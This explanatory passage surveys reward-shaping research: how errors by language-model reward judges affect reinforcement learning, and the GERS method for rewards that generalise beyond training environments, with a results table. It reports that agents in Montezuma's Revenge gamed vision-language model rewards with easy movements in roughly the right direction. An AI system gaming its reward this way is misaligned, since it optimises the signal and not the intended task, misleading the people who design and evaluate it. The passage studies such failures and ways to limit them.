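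### Rewarding failure or missing success

A language model can reward behaviour that fails (a false positive) or give no reward for behaviour that succeeds (a false negative). Several studies have found that false positives do more harm.

Suppose 1% of episodes succeed. If the model wrongly rewards 5% of the failures, about 6% of episodes earn a reward, and only 17% of those are real successes. If the model instead misses 5% of the successes, every rewarded episode is still a real success. The average reward is 0.95 higher for successes than for failures in both cases, but the variance of the reward is about six times as large with the false positives. When 60% of episodes succeed, the same false-positive rate means 97% of rewarded episodes are real successes. This may be one reason Plesner and colleagues found so little harm from noise.

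*Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) tested the effect of reward errors by randomly flipping rewards while an agent learned to reach goals. False positives slowed learning much more than false negatives. Huang and colleagues found the same in 2024 with simulated reward models that each made only one kind of error. They also proved that overestimating a state's value, but not underestimating it, loosens a bound on how far the policy falls short of the best one.

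Their main experiments used vision-language models that scored how closely an agent's behaviour matched a written instruction. The tasks came from Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, and a grid world. Agents given these rewards often did worse than agents given only a novelty bonus. To find out why, the researchers reversed recordings, added "do not" to instructions, swapped the order of two steps or cut one out. The models still gave high scores to behaviour that no longer fulfilled the instruction. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents learned to collect reward by making easy movements in roughly the right direction.

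Huang and colleagues' remedy, BiMI, replaces the similarity score with a yes/no reward and adds a term that limits reliance on noisy signals. They report much more efficient learning. A simpler version appears in *VLAW* (2026), a system for training robot policies. Its judge, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, too often classified failed attempts as successes. The researchers therefore counted an attempt as successful only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. This greatly reduced false positives in 40 attempts they labelled by hand. A strict threshold can also reject real successes, so it suits tasks where successes are frequent enough to lose a few.

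This asymmetry favours learned weights like those of BiPaRS, which can correct false positives but not false negatives.

### Rewards that fit only the training environment

A reward tuned on the training environment may produce a policy that earns a high return there but a much lower one in slightly different environments. Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* by scoring the upper level on separate validation environments. For the mouse that learned to go to the corner, these could have been mazes with the cheese in other places.

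The GERS method trains PPO agents on a simulated robot with normal physics. The shaped reward is the original reward plus a weighted sum of the robot's state and action variables. The upper level measures only the agent's return under the original reward, in 25 environments with different masses, friction or gravity. It adjusts the weights with CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that samples candidates, ranks them and then samples more densely around the best. GERS trains 60 agents in each of up to 100 rounds, and the best agent becomes the starting policy for the next round.

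The table gives average returns in 100 new environments over five runs. The third column is for agents trained directly on the normal environment and all 25 validation environments.

| Task | PPO, one environment | PPO, 26 environments | GERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 527 | 907 | 927 |
| Hopper | 622 | 1,260 | 1,674 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,563 | 4,956 | 3,992 |
| Ant | 2,155 | 2,741 | 2,566 |

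GERS beat ordinary PPO on every task, but no difference was statistically significant after correction for eight comparisons. None could have been, because with five runs per method the smallest p-value the test can produce is 2/252, or 0.0079, and the corrected threshold was 0.00625. On the pendulum and Hopper, all five GERS runs beat all five PPO runs, which gave the smallest possible p-value.

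A more serious doubt is whether the reward caused the improvement. GERS repeatedly picks the best of 60 policies by validation score, which could raise performance even if the reward never changed. Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge this and propose running the same selection with the original reward, but haven't done so. After a first stage of 30 million training steps, GERS also used up to about 490 million more, while the PPO baseline had only the first stage. The researchers say the baseline had already levelled off.

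The method also involves a trade-off in how long to train each agent. CMA-ES did not converge on a set of weights, which the researchers attribute to the short training of each candidate (81,920 steps), because it produced false rankings. Longer training would make the rankings more reliable, but it could also make the policies overfit to the single training environment.

All four tasks had dense rewards, and none involved a language model. The upper level could tune the weight on a language model's hint in the same way, since it needs only a final score from each validation environment. It would probably protect only against the kinds of variation those environments contain. GERS policies usually still performed adequately when one physical parameter went beyond the validation range, but their returns dropped sharply when two did.
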